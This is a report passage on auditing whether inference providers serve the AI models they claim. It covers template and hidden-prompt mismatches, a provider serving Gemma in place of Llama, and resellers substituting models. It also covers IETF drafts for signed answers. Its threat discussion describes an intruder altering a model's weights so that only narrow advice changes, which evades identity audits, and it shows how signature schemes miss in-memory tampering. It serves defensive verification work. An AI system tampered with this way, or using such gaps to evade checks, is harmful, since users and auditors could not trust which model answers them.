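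Many differences look more like mistakes or ordinary choices. A chat template is the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the system. Karvonen and colleagues found that Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older Llama template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of their deviation. The programmer Simon Willison points out that most AI labs leave quantisation and format conversion to others. He considers tool calls especially fragile, because models learn specific conventions for them and a provider that gets a detail wrong may struggle to find the problem. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, found that when some companies served Kimi K2, its tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those from Moonshot's own version.

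Providers also add text to the prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the input token counts that endpoints reported with the counts the official template should produce. Nine endpoints had a constant surplus of 1 to 25 tokens, which suggests a hidden prompt. Parikh found that 19 of 95 endpoints billed more input tokens than other providers of the same model did. At one Kimi K2.5 endpoint, nearly all of the surplus disappeared when the caller supplied a system prompt, so it was probably a default prompt that the caller's prompt replaced.

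Settings can matter as much as prompts. Of 15 endpoints serving DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 let the model reason before almost every answer, three never did, and one did on 38% of calls.

Such differences can easily make the correct model fail an audit. Parikh cites a result from *AgentProv* that a hidden prompt makes the test by Gao and colleagues reject the correct model 67% of the time. Some of the 11 endpoints that failed in 2024 may therefore have been running Meta's weights with a hidden prompt. Miao (2026) similarly found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that changing the settings can make the same model fail an audit.

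One endpoint in Parikh's audit offered Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4. The model called itself Gemma 4, and the provider billed Gemma's token counts. A provider trying to hide the swap would probably have suppressed at least the name, so this could have been a mistake. Of the other three mismatches, one is consistent with reasoning being turned off and two remain unexplained, including one in Mistral's own service for its own model.

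Deliberate deception is more plausible among unofficial resellers. In the audit that Guan cites, nearly half of their endpoints failed an identity test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three such services. At one, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official versions.

None of these audits traced a deviation to an intruder. When researchers identified a cause, it was usually a setting, a template or an added prompt. The audits are good evidence of how carefully and honestly providers serve models, but they provide almost no evidence about break-ins. Questions like "Name a color" were very unlikely to expose an attacker who changed only a model's advice on chest pain, for example.

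### The AViD workshop and other developers

On 17 May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could verify claims about AI systems. Proving which version of a model is running received considerable attention, according to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *AViD Workshop 2026* calls this "technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful" and describes it as a testing ground for harder problems, such as proving how much computation a training run used.

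The argument is that auditors and developers both benefit. An auditor could confirm that the model in use is the one evaluators tested, and a developer could detect tampering by insiders. Developers therefore have a reason to build the system even if no law requires it.

According to the summary, however, many of the methods are not ready to deploy at scale. It says confidential computing is typically not yet suitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Proofs have become much faster in two years, but the summary forecasts real-time proofs for such models only "in coming years". Roy Rinberg, who led the work on limiting hidden data in a model's answers, presented a prototype that reruns a model and allows for the differences between honest runs.

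Anthropic is the only developer the summary mentions as having committed to verifiable inference. The summary gives this as an example, not as the result of an industry survey, so other developers may have similar projects. Some have published related work. Moonshot AI released the tool it uses to compare other providers of its Kimi K2 model and test whether they serve it properly. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp relies on attestation, mainly to keep messages private. Neither is designed to show that an individual answer came from the right weights.

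### Draft standards for signed answers

If every provider signed answers differently, customers would need separate software for each. Several people have proposed common formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but none of the three drafts described here has become a standard. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless their authors renew or replace them. All three have an author's surname in their file names, which is the IETF's convention for drafts that no working group has adopted.

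The most ambitious proposal is Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026), published on 31 March and due to expire on 2 October. It describes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights, any quantised version and the server to each answer. The signature on an answer covers the time, a number that the server uses only once, and hashes of the question, the answer and the weights. The customer's software rejects a number it has seen before and should normally reject a signature more than five minutes old. Sharif wrote that no system in use signed individual answers in a way that tied them to a model version and its training data. He works for a security company and has a stake in the proposal, but Anthropic's internal signing does not clearly contradict his claim, since the company has not described any link to training data.

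*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for models that run in enclaves, containing the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and information from the attestation report. The draft calls the receipt evidence rather than a verdict, because the customer's software still has to examine the attestation report. A third draft on signed receipts, *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), warns that a public key included in a receipt does not show who issued the receipt. An attacker could sign a false answer with a new key and include that key, so the customer has to obtain the issuer's key separately.

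A common format would make signatures easier to check but would not solve the problem in the hospital example. In Sharif's design, the server copies a hash recorded at deployment into every signature, and it would keep doing so after an intruder changed the weights in memory.
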